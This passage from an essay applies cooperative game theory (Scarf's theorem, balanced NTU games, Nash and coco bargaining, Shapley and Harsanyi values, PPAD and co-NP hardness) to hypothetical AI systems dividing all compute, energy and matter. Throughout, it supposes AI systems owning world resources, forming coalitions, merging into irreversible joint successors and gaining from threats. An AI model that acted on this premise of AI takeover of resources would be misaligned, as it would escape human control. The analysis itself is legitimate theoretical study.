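A resource's value to a system can also depend on where or when the system receives it. Suppose one unit of compute is available this year and another next year. A is in a hurry, so it values this year's unit at 4 and next year's at 1, while B values each at 1. If A starts with both, it gives B next year's unit first, which moves the utilities from (5, 0) to (4, 1), a rate of one for one. After that, A loses 4 for each 1 that B gains. Compute at two dates behaves like two resources, as does energy in two places when shipping is expensive.

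Transfers can lose value. In one model in *Happy family of stable marriages* (2018), a man who gives up w raises his partner's payoff by only βw, where β is between 0 and 1. *The nonlinear Bernstein-Schrödinger equation in Economics* (2015) gives the example of partners who exchange favours, where the giver may lose more or less than the receiver gains. A constant loss in one direction still amounts to an exchange rate, but losses in both directions can rule out a single constant rate. Suppose A and B each own 10 machines built for their own work, and a machine is worth 1 to its owner but 0.6 to the other system. The frontier then goes from (16, 0) to (10, 10) to (0, 16). A loses 0.6 for each 1 that B gains when it returns B's machines, but 1 for each 0.6 when it hands over its own, so the frontier has a corner at (10, 10), like the one in the compute and energy example.

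Schlegel's *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect transfer. In the pure case, a party's utility need not be linear in what it receives, but only the total matters. With frictions, it also matters which trade each payment comes from. Suppose A gets three machines from B and two from C. In the pure case, A values them as five machines. With frictions, they may be worth less to A than five from B, because C's machines suit A badly.

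These complications are familiar in economics. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes matching models that drop transferable utility to allow for taxes, bargaining frictions and risk aversion. These models still have equilibria, and there are methods for computing them. The lack of a constant exchange rate also does not by itself make the core empty.

### Whether market prices supply the missing rate

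A defender of the currency view could say that every resource has an exchange rate, since compute and energy already have market prices. Economic theory supports this in one important case. Bergstrom says that if the relative prices of private goods stay fixed and there are no public goods, economists can treat all those goods as a single good, wealth, and lose nothing by assuming transferable utility.

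Suppose A and B can trade with outsiders who will always exchange a unit of compute for a unit of energy. A and B's pool is then worth 2 units of either resource. If A gets the whole pool, A can exchange the energy for compute and reach a utility of 4. If B gets it, B can likewise reach 4 by exchanging the compute for energy. The frontier is now a straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 4), which touches the old frontier at (2, 2) and lies outside it everywhere else. An AI system that rents processors and buys electricity at posted prices is probably in a similar position, since its purchases barely affect those prices.

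But if A and B hold all the compute and energy there is, no outsiders keep the price steady. Suppose A starts with 90% of both resources and the two systems trade at competitive prices. A ends up with all the compute and some of the energy. It will hold both only if it is indifferent between them at the market price, so a unit of compute must buy two units of energy. If B starts with 90% of both, a unit of compute buys only half a unit of energy, and if they start with equal shares, it buys one. The price therefore varies fourfold depending on how much each system owns at the start.

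Competitive prices are therefore not evidence that utility is transferable. Shubik points out that the theory of competitive markets does not require utility to be transferable or comparable, and requires money only for bookkeeping. The theory also assumes that no trader can influence prices, which is implausible when three systems own everything.

Shubik nevertheless thought that the frontier of a large economy might be roughly flat, partly because people have similar tastes and partly because many production processes yield about twice as much from twice the inputs. Systems with unrelated goals would lack similar tastes, but production might still make their frontier roughly flat. Bergstrom describes households that make their own goods at constant returns to scale. Technology then fixes the relative values of those goods, as long as the household uses no more than one input that it can't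 buy or make. With two such inputs, utility is typically not transferable.

Compute and energy are two such inputs for A and B when they own everything and can't convert one into the other. If they could convert a unit of energy into a unit of compute and back, they would in effect have one resource, and the frontier would again be straight from (4, 0) to (0, 4). But it seems easier to build processors with energy than to get the energy back out of them. If A and B can only convert energy into compute, the rate is one for one from (4, 0) to (2, 2), where A has given up all the energy. From there to (0, 3), A has to give up compute, which B can't convert into energy, and B gains only half of what A loses.

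## Scarf's theorem: stable division without a currency

Three systems that together own all compute, energy and matter can have a stable division of these resources even if there is no constant exchange rate between their goals. In *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967), Herbert Scarf proved that a non-transferable utility (NTU) game has a non-empty core whenever it is balanced. If each system owns its resources and cares only about what it ends up holding, the game is balanced under a fairly mild assumption about preferences, so some division is stable. Finding it can be much harder than it would be with a currency.

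### The theorem and its conditions

In an NTU game, V(S) is the set of utility combinations that coalition S can reach for its members. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, give the theorem in its current form, with these conditions on V(S):

- *It is closed.* If a coalition can get as near as it likes to a combination of utilities, it can also reach that combination exactly. If the grand coalition could reach any total below 10 but not 10 itself, its members could always do slightly better, so they would block every division.
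- *It contains everything worse than what it contains.* If A and B can reach utilities of 7 and 7, they can also reach 7 and 5, for example by leaving some of B's resources idle.
- *It is neither empty nor unlimited.* Every coalition can reach something, and none can reach everything.
- *It is bounded where it matters.* Among the combinations that give each member at least what it could secure alone, there is a limit to how much any member can get.

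V(S) does not have to be bounded everywhere. If A and B can make 70 credits in a game with transferable utility (TU), V({A, B}) includes 1,070 for A and −1,000 for B, and the two numbers can be arbitrarily extreme. Bludov (2026) explains in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* that such combinations have no effect on the core, because a party that can secure more by itself will block them.

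The game must also be balanced, meaning that the grand coalition can reach any combination of utilities that the coalitions in a balanced collection can each deliver to their own members. The three pairs, each with weight 1/2, are a balanced collection, so if A and B can reach (a, b), A and C can reach (a, c), and B and C can reach (b, c), then all three together must be able to reach (a, b, c).

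The earlier game, in which each pair can make 90 credits and all three together only 120, fails this test because every pair can give its members 45 each, but the grand coalition can't give all three that much. The test works the same way when frontiers are curved. Suppose each pair can reach any utilities whose squares add up to at most 100, as when a pair has 100 units of compute to divide and x units are worth √x to each party. The grand coalition must then be able to reach every combination in which no two of the squares add up to more than 100, including the one that gives each party √50, or about 7.07.

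The theorem doesn't require comparing one party's utility with another's. Shapley notes that the coalitions' sets are often convex in applications, but that his own proof doesn't need this. It uses only the order of each party's utilities and which of them are close together. Replacing A's utility of √x with x or log(1 + x) would change the shape of the sets, but a balanced game would stay balanced. The theorem therefore covers systems whose goals have no common unit, which is the first of the three meanings of "incommensurable".

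### Why ownership leads to balance

The main application is to parties that trade what they own. Suppose A owns 12 units of compute, B owns 12 units of energy and C owns 12 units of matter. Each cares only about what it ends up holding, and each has *convex preferences*, meaning that if two holdings each reach some level of utility, so does any mixture of them. If A would settle for 6 units of compute with 6 of energy, and also for 6 of compute with 6 of matter, it would settle for half of each package.

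The table shows one plan for each pair, along with the average of the plans when each has weight 1/2.

| Plan | A's holding | B's holding | C's holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | 6 compute, 6 energy | 6 compute, 6 energy | |
| A and C alone | 6 compute, 6 matter | | 6 compute, 6 matter |
| B and C alone | | 6 energy, 6 matter | 6 energy, 6 matter |
| Average | 6 compute, 3 energy, 3 matter | 3 compute, 6 energy, 3 matter | 3 compute, 3 energy, 6 matter |

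The average uses exactly 12 units of each resource, so the three systems can carry it out. This would be true of any plans the pairs made, because A's compute is available to two of the three pairs and each of those pairs counts for half, so the average uses A's compute exactly once. The same goes for B's energy and C's matter.

The average also leaves nobody worse off. Suppose A's utility is √compute + √energy + √matter, B's is the same except that energy counts double, and C's is compute + energy + 3 × matter. A gets about 4.90 in either of its pairs and 5.91 from the average. B gets about 7.35 in either pair and 8.36 from the average. C gets 24 every time, because its utility is linear, so averaging two equally good holdings gives one that is just as good.

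The general proof, which Shapley sets out in full, has the same two steps. Let e_i be what party i owns, let x_i^S be what it holds under coalition S's plan, and let w_S be the weight of S. Give each party the average of its holdings across the coalitions it belongs to:

x_i = Σ w_S x_i^S, summed over the coalitions S that contain i

The weights of those coalitions sum to 1, so x_i is a true average, and by convexity it is at least as good for party i as the level that all its coalitions could guarantee. Since each coalition hands out only what its members own, the total of all the averages is

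Σ_i x_i = Σ_S w_S (Σ_{i in S} e_i) = Σ_i e_i

which is exactly what the parties own between them. The game is therefore balanced, and by Scarf's theorem its core is non-empty. The parties don't need a currency, a linear goal or a resource that everyone wants. Nor does anyone have to take prices as given, which would be an unrealistic assumption about three systems that own everything.

The average plan is usually not stable. In the example, A could give C one unit of matter for two units of compute. This would raise A's utility from 5.91 to about 5.97 and C's from 24 to 25, and if they passed B a small part of their gains, all three would be better off. Averaging shows only that the game is balanced, and we need Scarf's theorem to conclude that some other division is stable.

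Shapley's proof also allows each party to turn some resources into others, as long as a party that can carry out two production plans can also carry out any mixture of them. A factory that is useless until it is finished breaks this rule. If coalitions have technologies that no single member has, the grand coalition must be able to produce the weighted total of what the coalitions in a balanced collection produce separately. It could do this if, for instance, it could run each pair's factory half the time.

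### What the argument assumes

The most important premise is that a coalition controls only what its members own. Each of the three systems belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' resources always add up to exactly twice the pool. In an earlier example with an empty core, the three systems could together secure 12 units of compute and each pair could secure 9. The pairs' totals add up to 27, more than twice 12, so no division of the 12 units among owners could produce that game. At least one pair must be able to take something that belongs to the third system, and Scarf's theorem gives no guarantee once coalitions can do that.

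When AI systems jointly control a pool, joint control doesn't settle who owns what. If any two of three systems could keep the whole pool, the game would be the same as three people dividing a dollar by majority vote, and no division would be stable. The theorem can help only once something determines which part of the pool each system could take if it left. A system that owns nothing gets nothing in any stable division, because the others could keep its share and divide it among themselves.

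Convexity is a weaker assumption than linearity. It allows diminishing returns and goals that need resources in fixed proportions, but it fails for goals with thresholds. Suppose three systems each own 1 unit of matter and 10 units of energy. Each unit of energy is worth 1 to every system. Two units of matter make a telescope worth 6, and matter is otherwise useless. Any pair can build one telescope and gain 6. All three together have 3 units of matter, which is still only enough for one telescope, so they also gain 6. They would have to gain at least 9 for no pair to block, so the core is empty. Averaging the pairs' plans doesn't help, because a system that gets 2 units of matter in one plan and none in the other gets 1 unit on average, which is worthless to it.

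Energy is a currency in this example, since every system values each unit at 1, yet no stable division exists. Ownership with convex preferences guarantees a stable division even without a currency. If the systems can gamble, their plans also include bets, and convexity then rules out risk-seeking preferences.

The argument also assumes that each system cares only about its own holding. If C objects to how A uses its compute, C may find two plans acceptable but not their average.

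### How Scarf proved it

Scarf's proof is a search procedure. It first lists a finite number of plans for each coalition, with each entry naming the coalition and the utility the plan would give each member. It then looks for a set of entries, as many as there are parties, that has two properties. Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, states these properties in terms of two matrices.

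- A set of entries is a *feasible basis* if its coalitions form a balanced collection.
- A set of entries is *subordinating* if no plan in the whole list beats its floor. The floor is a combination of utilities that gives each party the lowest utility it gets from any entry in the set that includes it. A plan beats the floor if it gives every member of its coalition more than that.

If a set has both properties, its floor is a division that is stable against the listed plans. Every coalition in the set can give its members at least the floor. Because these coalitions form a balanced collection and the game is balanced, the grand coalition can give everyone the floor too. No coalition has a listed plan that would make all its members better off than the floor does.

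The procedure keeps two sets, one feasible and one subordinating, that share all but one of their entries. The feasible set starts with the three entries in which A, B and C each act alone. At each step, the procedure adds to the feasible set the one entry that only the subordinating set has, then removes the one earlier entry whose removal keeps the set feasible. If the two sets now match, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it removes the same entry from the subordinating set and replaces it with the only new entry that keeps that set subordinating.

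Each step of the search is forced, both forward and in reverse. The search is like a walk through a building where the first room has one door and no room has more than two. Someone who never turns back can't return to an earlier room, because that room would need another door. The building has finitely many rooms, so the walk must end in another room with one door, and the only such rooms are those where the two sets are the same.

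This gives a division that is stable against the plans on the list. Scarf then repeats this with longer and longer lists. The boundedness condition keeps the utilities within a limited region, so a subsequence of them converges to some combination. Because the sets V(S) are closed, the grand coalition can reach that combination, and no coalition can block it.

### Shapley's proof and its recent versions

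Shapley proved Scarf's theorem in a way he considered more intuitive, based on Sperner's lemma. The lemma concerns a large triangle cut into small triangles, with every corner of every small triangle labeled 1, 2 or 3. If the large triangle's own corners have different labels, and points along each side use only the labels of that side's ends, then at least one small triangle has all three labels. Shapley proved a version in which the labels are coalitions instead of single parties, and the coalitions at the corners of some small triangle form a balanced collection.

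Balance can be pictured using a triangle with A, B and C at its corners, where each coalition is represented by the midpoint of its members' corners. A collection of coalitions is balanced exactly when the triangle's centre lies within the shape that their points span. The three pairs are balanced because the midpoints of the sides form a smaller triangle around the centre. The pair {A, B} and the single party C are also balanced, because the centre lies on the line between C's corner and the midpoint of the opposite side.

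To apply this to a game, we let each point of the triangle stand for a pattern of differences between the parties' utilities. We keep those differences fixed and raise everyone's utility equally until only one coalition, or a few tied coalitions, can still deliver its members' utilities, then label the point with that coalition or those tied coalitions. The regions of some balanced collection meet at a point. There, each coalition in the collection can deliver its members' utilities but no more, so the grand coalition can deliver everyone's, and no coalition can do better for its members and block the outcome. Louis Billera pointed out that one lemma in Shapley's first version was wrong and helped repair it, and Shapley published a correction in 1973.

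Bludov derives Scarf's theorem from an argument of this kind that also proves the duality theorem of linear programming. Bondareva had used duality to settle the case with transferable utility, so both results now follow from the same argument. In Bludov's version, the straight boundaries of a linear programme can bend within limits, and the sets they enclose need not be convex.

Scarf's and Shapley's arguments both use the assumption of balance only in the last step. Without it, they still prove that every NTU game has a non-empty *fractional core*, which Bludov and Musin interpret as players dividing their time among coalitions. In the game where each pair can make 90 credits and all three can make 120, each system could spend half its time with each of the others and receive 45 credits. No coalition could do better for all its members. The total is 135 credits, more than the grand coalition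 can make. AI systems that could split their resources among several joint projects might therefore have a stable arrangement even in an unbalanced game, provided that a project run at half scale yields half as much. Bludov and Musin also show that if coalitions can threaten outsiders, even the fractional core can be empty.

### An exact condition

Balance is sufficient for a non-empty core in both TU and NTU games, but it is necessary only in TU games. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) illustrates this with an example from Billera. By themselves, A and B can reach any utilities that add up to at most 2. If C joins them, A and B can get at most 1 each and C at most 0. No other coalition can give any of its members more than 0.

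The division (1, 1, 0) is stable, because A and B could both gain only if they had more than 2 between them. It is also the only stable division, since any other gives A and B less than 2 in total or C less than 0. But the game is not balanced, because the grand coalition can't reach (2, 0, 0), even though A and B can reach 2 and 0 without C, and C can reach 0 alone.

Billera proposed a more general form of balance in 1970. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, explain it in terms of the rates at which members of a coalition can transfer utility. With transferable utility the rate is one for one, so every member of a coalition counts equally when we check whether a collection of coalitions is balanced. Scarf kept this equal counting for NTU games, where one-for-one transfers may not be possible. Billera allowed members to count unequally, so that the coalition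 of A and B might count A at 1/3 and B at 2/3, but the proportions had to stay fixed. His condition is necessary and sufficient for a stable division when every coalition's frontier is straight, whatever its slope. It is not necessary in general, because his own example has a stable division but fails the condition for every choice of fixed proportions.

Predtetchinski and Herings let the proportions depend on the utilities. At (2, 0, 0), where A has more than B, they count B more heavily than A in the coalition {A, B}. This coalition and C alone are no longer balanced, because part of A's share is left over. A balanced collection would have to include A alone or A with C, and neither can give A more than 0. So (2, 0, 0) no longer violates the balancedness condition. They prove that an NTU game has a non-empty core if and only if some rule of this kind makes it balanced.

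So an exact account of stability does involve exchange rates, but the rates can vary from one division to another, as they did for A and B with compute and energy. The condition is less useful as a test of whether a stable division exists. Predtetchinski and Herings prove that every game with a non-empty core has a suitable rule by constructing the rule from a stable division, so anyone who could follow the construction would already know the answer. Hans Keiding and Lars Thorlund-Petersen published another exact condition in 1987, but applying it means constructing a second game and a series of games that approximate it.

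### How hard a stable division is to find

Scarf's procedure always reaches an answer, but in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the input. The procedure is therefore not efficient by computer scientists' definition, which requires that running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions exist for the same reason that Scarf's do. In the standard example, we get the starting point of a path and a quick way to compute the next and previous points from any point. No point has more than one way in and one way out, so the path must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. The number of points can be exponential in the size of the input, and no known shortcut always works.

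A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class PPAD and an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. Kintali proved that finding the set of entries in Scarf's procedure is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues, 2009) extended the result to finding a point in the core of a balanced NTU game. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, even an approximate method cannot stay efficient as both the game and the required precision grow.

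These results apply to games in which the input lists every coalition's efficient options. Kintali and colleagues point out that with transferable utility, linear programming can efficiently find a stable division from such a list. A currency would therefore help the systems find a stable division, even when one exists without it.

Checking a proposed division is a separate problem. We can show that a division is unstable by naming one coalition and a plan that makes all its members better off. Proving stability requires ruling out every coalition, and n parties can form 2^n − 1 of them. Three systems can form 7, but 30 can form more than a billion. The class co-NP consists of problems in which every "no" has a short proof of this kind. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and an efficient method for one would show that P = NP.

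Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026) prove in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* that checking whether a proposed division is stable is co-NP-complete, even in a very simple family of balanced games. Each party owns one unit of a single resource, and a coalition pools its units to produce goods that all its members share. No party dislikes any of the goods, and the proposed division gives every party a utility of 1.

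The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a game. The puzzle has three groups of n items and a list of permitted triples, each with one item from every group. A solution is a set of n triples that together include every item exactly once. The game has one party for each item and one for each triple, with valuations that make a coalition profitable only if it contains all the items and exactly n triples that cover them. Some coalition can block the proposal exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient way to check stability would also efficiently determine whether a solution exists.

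Checking whether a division is stable would still be hard with a currency. Martínez Mori and Toriello cite an earlier proof that it is also co-NP-complete for games of pooled production with transferable utility. But Guillermo Owen showed in 1975 how to compute a stable division in those games by linear programming. His method puts a price on each resource and pays each party the value of what it owns, and the prices can be used to prove that no coalition can do better. The parties can adopt that division without having to check an arbitrary one.

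Very capable AI systems would face the same limits, but how much the limits matter depends on the number of systems. With three systems and a list of 1,000 plans, an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly 166 million sets of three entries. With 30 systems and a list of the same length, there are more than 10^57 sets of 30. More intelligent systems would find better shortcuts for particular games, but if the usual conjectures in complexity theory are true, no efficient method works for every game. The results concern the worst case, and typical games may be much easier. Martínez Mori and Toriello also developed an algorithm for choosing among stable outcomes and applied it to planning Chicago's bus services.

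They also stress that their result limits anyone's ability to certify that no blocking coalition can form, but doesn't prevent one from forming. This suggests that a division among many AI systems could last for a long time because no one had found a coalition that would gain by leaving. Once a system found one, the division could collapse quickly, because that system could easily show the coalition's other members that they would gain.

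### Systems that cannot rank every pair of holdings

Scarf's theorem assumes that each party has a utility function, which a system with gaps in its preferences would not have. Kim Border extended the theorem to such parties in 1984. Yannelis (1985), in *On Cores of Weakly Balanced Games Without Ordered Preferences*, describes the approach, which replaces each party's utility function with a list, for every option, of the options the party strictly prefers to it. A party may be unable to rank two options, and its preferences may even be circular. A coalition blocks a plan if it can carry out another that every member strictly prefers.

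Border defines balance in terms of plans instead of utilities. If each coalition in a balanced collection has a feasible plan, the weighted average of those plans must be feasible for everyone together. Systems that trade what they own meet this condition, because the argument about the total of the averages doesn't depend on utility. Convexity now requires that no option be an average of options that the party strictly prefers to it. Strict preferences must also hold under small changes in the options. With these conditions and some technical ones on what coalitions can do, the core is non-empty. Bonnisseau and Iehlé later derived Border's result from their own theorem.

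The weaker condition that Yannelis proposed in place of balance does not guarantee a nonempty core. It requires only that any coalition's plan be feasible when everyone outside the coalition acts alone. When three people divide a dollar by majority vote, two of them can take the dollar and leave the third with nothing, which is a feasible division for all three. The game therefore meets the weaker condition, along with Yannelis's other assumptions, but its core is empty. Border's stronger condition excludes this game because averaging the three pairs' plans would hand out a dollar and a half.

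Gaps in preferences make a stable division easier to reach, because a coalition can recruit a system only by offering something it strictly prefers. Suppose C holds 8 units of compute and 4 of energy, and can't rank this against 4 units of compute and 8 of energy. A coalition can't recruit C by offering the second holding, and adding one more unit of energy might not be enough either, just as a small improvement to a legal career might not make someone prefer it to a musical one. But if C had started with the second holding, it would be equally unwilling to switch to the first, so what it ends up with could depend largely on which holding the others offered first.

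## The case that a weighted compromise can replace a currency

Scarf's theorem guarantees a stable division in many games, but it gives the systems no rule for choosing among stable divisions. With a currency, they could add up their gains and share out the total. Some people think capable systems could do without a currency by agreeing on a weight for each system's utility and then using all their resources to maximize the weighted sum.

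The agreement could take the form of a new AI system. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as companies or nations, that jointly build an AI system to act for both. If the parties were themselves AI systems, they could hand their resources to a joint successor and stop acting separately, which amounts to merging their utility functions. They might not have to write those functions down, because if A and B could each isolate the part of itself that scores outcomes, the successor could maximise a weighted average of the two scores. But a system's goals may be too entangled with the rest of its neural network to isolate. A would also have a reason to inflate its scores, because multiplying them all by 100 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 100. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems for a theory of such bargains.

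### Weights as local prices

Suppose A and B can draw lots between any two plans. The set of expected utilities they can reach is then convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For any point on the utility frontier, no reachable point is better for both systems, so we can draw a straight line through that point that leaves the whole set on one side. The line has the equation w_A × a + w_B × b = k, where neither weight is negative, and no reachable point makes the left side larger than k. Every efficient point therefore maximises some weighted sum. Without the lots, a frontier could have dents, and a point inside a dent would not maximise any weighted sum.

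The weights also act as an exchange rate. In the earlier case, A and B divide 100 units of compute, and each gets √x utility from x units. If A has 90 units and B has 10, their utilities are about 9.49 and 3.16. When a little compute moves from A to B, B gains about three times as much utility as A loses, so the weights at this point are 3 for A and 1 for B. We can think of these weights as prices in a virtual currency, where a point of A's utility costs 3 units and a point of B's costs 1. For small changes, A and B can calculate in this currency as if they had transferable utility (TU). The prices change along the frontier and are equal when each has 50 units of compute.

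Where the frontier has a straight stretch, the same weights fit every point on it, so the systems need another rule to choose one. At a corner, like the one in the compute and energy example, many different weights fit the same point.

### Choosing the weights

Efficiency alone doesn't determine the weights. Critch points out that a machine that serves the first party and ignores the second is efficient, though no two nations would agree to build it. One way to choose the weights is to treat the virtual currency as real. We take a point on the frontier, convert everyone's utility into the currency using the weights for that point, work out a fair division as if utility were transferable, and convert the result back. If we get the point we started from, we keep it; otherwise, we try another.

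Suppose A and B get nothing unless they agree, so a fair division gives them equal amounts of the currency. When A has 90 units of compute, their utilities are worth about 31.6 units of currency in total, or 15.8 each. That buys A a utility of 5.3 and B a utility of 15.8. But B's utility would be only 10 even if it held all the compute, so this point fails the test. When they have 50 units of compute each, both prices are 1 and the total is about 14.1. Each system's half is 7.07, which equals the utility it already has, so the division requires no transfer of the imaginary currency.

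This point is also the *Nash bargaining solution*, the feasible division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The product is 50 when the systems split the compute equally and 30 when A has 90 units.

The parties' payoffs without an agreement often depend on what they threaten to do. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If both go to the beach, they earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, but the second then earns only $80.

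If the vendors can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai recommend what they call the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive, which splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both vendors get the average of their earnings, which is at most $340. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between its own earnings and the other's, which is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second if both play well. The coco value is therefore $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, which they can reach if the first takes the beach and pays the second $160.

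If the vendors can't pay each other, the best they can do is draw lots for the beach. Shifting the odds towards the second vendor lowers the first's expected earnings by $3 for every $1 it adds to the second's. A dollar for the second vendor is therefore worth three times as much in the virtual currency as a dollar for the first. At this rate, the competitive part of the game is worth nothing to either vendor, so they should get equal amounts of the virtual currency. A fair coin toss achieves this, giving them expected earnings of $420 and $140. A point is called a *CoCo equilibrium* if it passes the test when the coco value defines a fair division. Here it matches the Nash solution that Kalai and Kalai calculate with both vendors threatening to go to the beach.

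Both vendors do better with real money, one by $20 and the other by $100. The virtual currency helps them choose a point on their existing frontier, but real payments would give them a better one.

The coco value also rewards threats. Suppose A acquires a device that would lower B's utility by 10 units of their shared currency without changing A's own utility. The coco value then requires B to pay A 5 units, even if A never uses the device. AI systems that expected to divide resources by this rule would have a reason to invent worse and worse threats.

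### What real payments add

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on bargaining, gives a more extreme example than the hot-dog vendors. Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. The Nash solution without payments gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob instead took all the tokens and paid Alice $400 million, he would keep $600 million and both would be better off.

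According to the essay, side payments carry information that utilities alone do not. Bargaining rules such as Nash's ignore the scale of each party's utility, so they treat this case as if Alice and Bob could both get the same price. Ignoring scale is usually a virtue, but Alice's willingness to sell her tokens to Bob is a fact about the world that shows splitting the tokens equally is wasteful. The essay argues that Alice and Bob should each end up with half the money, because neither can get any of it without the other's consent. One reader objected that this gives Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate, so even real money doesn't settle what is fair.

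AI systems with unrelated goals could be in the same position. If B uses compute far better than A does, A should sell its compute to B, but only if B has something A can use more of. The essay suggests that agents could pay one another in weights in their joint successor's utility function, which are useful to any system whose goal the successor can advance.

Weights would be a poor currency, though, because their value isn't constant. In the example with 100 units of compute, if the two weights must sum to 1, raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 increases its utility from 7.07 to 9.49. Raising it by another 0.25, to 1, adds only about 0.5. At a corner of the frontier, a small increase in A's weight might not change either system's utility.

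### When the parties disagree about the facts

A fixed weighted sum is efficient when the parties have the same beliefs, but Critch shows that it can be inefficient when they don't. In his example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The first owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. The second owner believes the reverse.

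Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner if it looks red and to the second if it looks green. Each owner then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't match this. If the larger weight is less than twice the smaller, it always cuts the cake in half. If the larger weight is more than twice the smaller, the owner with that weight always gets everything. At exactly twice, the robot is indifferent between these two options, but the owner with less weight still can't expect more than 20.

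The efficient policy changes the weights as evidence comes in. After each observation, the robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given it. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 9 to 1, and the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner. After three such observations in a row, the weights would be 729 to 1. Critch proves that every efficient policy must shift priorities this way, towards whoever predicts the machine's observations better. He assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so each is happy to bet on being right.

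The same reasoning applies to A and B if they build a joint successor while disagreeing about, for example, how much energy a new kind of reactor will produce. Both would agree in advance to let the weights shift, but one of them would later lose most of its influence over resources it had contributed. That party would then probably do better to take its resources back, so the bargain works only if the successor can't be undone. Critch's condition doesn't account for what each party could get without an agreement, which he lists as another open problem.

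### Three or more parties

With more than two systems, a fair division should also reflect what smaller coalitions can achieve on their own. When utility is transferable, the usual rule is the *Shapley value*, which gives each system its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the systems could join. Economists have extended it to games of non-transferable utility (NTU) in at least three ways, all using weights.

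- *The Shapley NTU value* (1969) applies one set of weights to every coalition. Each coalition counts as making the largest weighted sum it can reach, as if its members could share that sum freely. We then compute the Shapley value, convert it back into utilities and keep it if the grand coalition can reach it.
- *The Harsanyi value* (1963) also uses one set of weights, but each coalition must have a division it can actually carry out. Each coalition's agreement adds the same weighted amount to every member's payoff, and a party's total is the sum of these amounts. The final division must also maximise the weighted sum for the grand coalition. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, describes it as a division that is egalitarian and utilitarian at the same weights.
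- *The Maschler–Owen consistent value* (1992) lets each coalition have its own weights, taken from its own frontier, and averages marginal contributions.

All three rules reduce to the Shapley value when utility is transferable and to the Nash bargaining solution when there are only two parties. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, treats these as minimum requirements for any such rule, along with the condition that rescaling one party's utility must not change the outcome. Extending the CoCo equilibrium to many parties leads back to Harsanyi's approach.

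The three rules can still disagree. In an example from Ju and Vidal-Puga, in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, one party has coffee beans, another has water and a third has sugar. Together, they can divide 1 unit of utility in any way they like. Without sugar, coffee is worth only half as much to the owner of the beans, so that party and the owner of the water can reach utilities x and y that satisfy 2x + y ≤ 1. No other pair can make anything. If we count only utilities of zero or more, the rules give these divisions:

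| Rule | Beans | Water | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley NTU value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Harsanyi value | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Consistent value | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The Shapley NTU value gives the owner of the sugar nothing because it treats the virtual currency as real. Without sugar, the owners of the beans and the water can make 1 unit of utility if the owner of the water drinks all the coffee. The rule assumes that this party could then transfer half a unit to the owner of the beans, but it has no way to do so. Sugar is useful because it reduces the utility lost in giving some to the owner of the beans, but the rule assumes that such transfers already happen without loss. An AI system whose only contribution was to help others compensate one another could also receive nothing.

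All three divisions are in the core. The owners of the beans and water can block a division only if it gives them x and y with 2x + y < 1, and in all three, 2x + y is at least 4/3.

Each rule has arguments in its favour, but they don't single one out. Hart (1990) explains that the same axioms characterise the Shapley NTU value when applied only to what the grand coalition's members receive, and the Harsanyi value when applied to a full list of payoffs for every coalition. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, model the bargaining itself and arrive at the consistent value. They also prove that, within a certain class of variations on their procedure, any that leads to the Shapley value when utility is transferable must lead to the consistent value.

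Ju and Vidal-Puga get a different result from a procedure that never permanently excludes anyone. Parties take turns proposing rules for what every coalition would do, and coalitions that accept a proposal merge. If the parties don't all agree on one rule by the end of a round, they usually start again, but there is some chance that bargaining stops and each coalition is left with what it agreed. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the expected outcome approaches a Shapley NTU value. They say it is an open question how to find a similar procedure for the Harsanyi value. AI systems that preferred different rules might therefore also disagree about how to bargain.

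### A fair division that two parties would refuse

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that these rules can recommend outcomes that rational players would never accept. In a version of his best-known example, systems A and B get 0.5 each if they work together. If either works with C instead, C gets 0.7 and its partner gets 0.3. A system alone gets nothing, and all three together can only draw lots to decide which pair forms.

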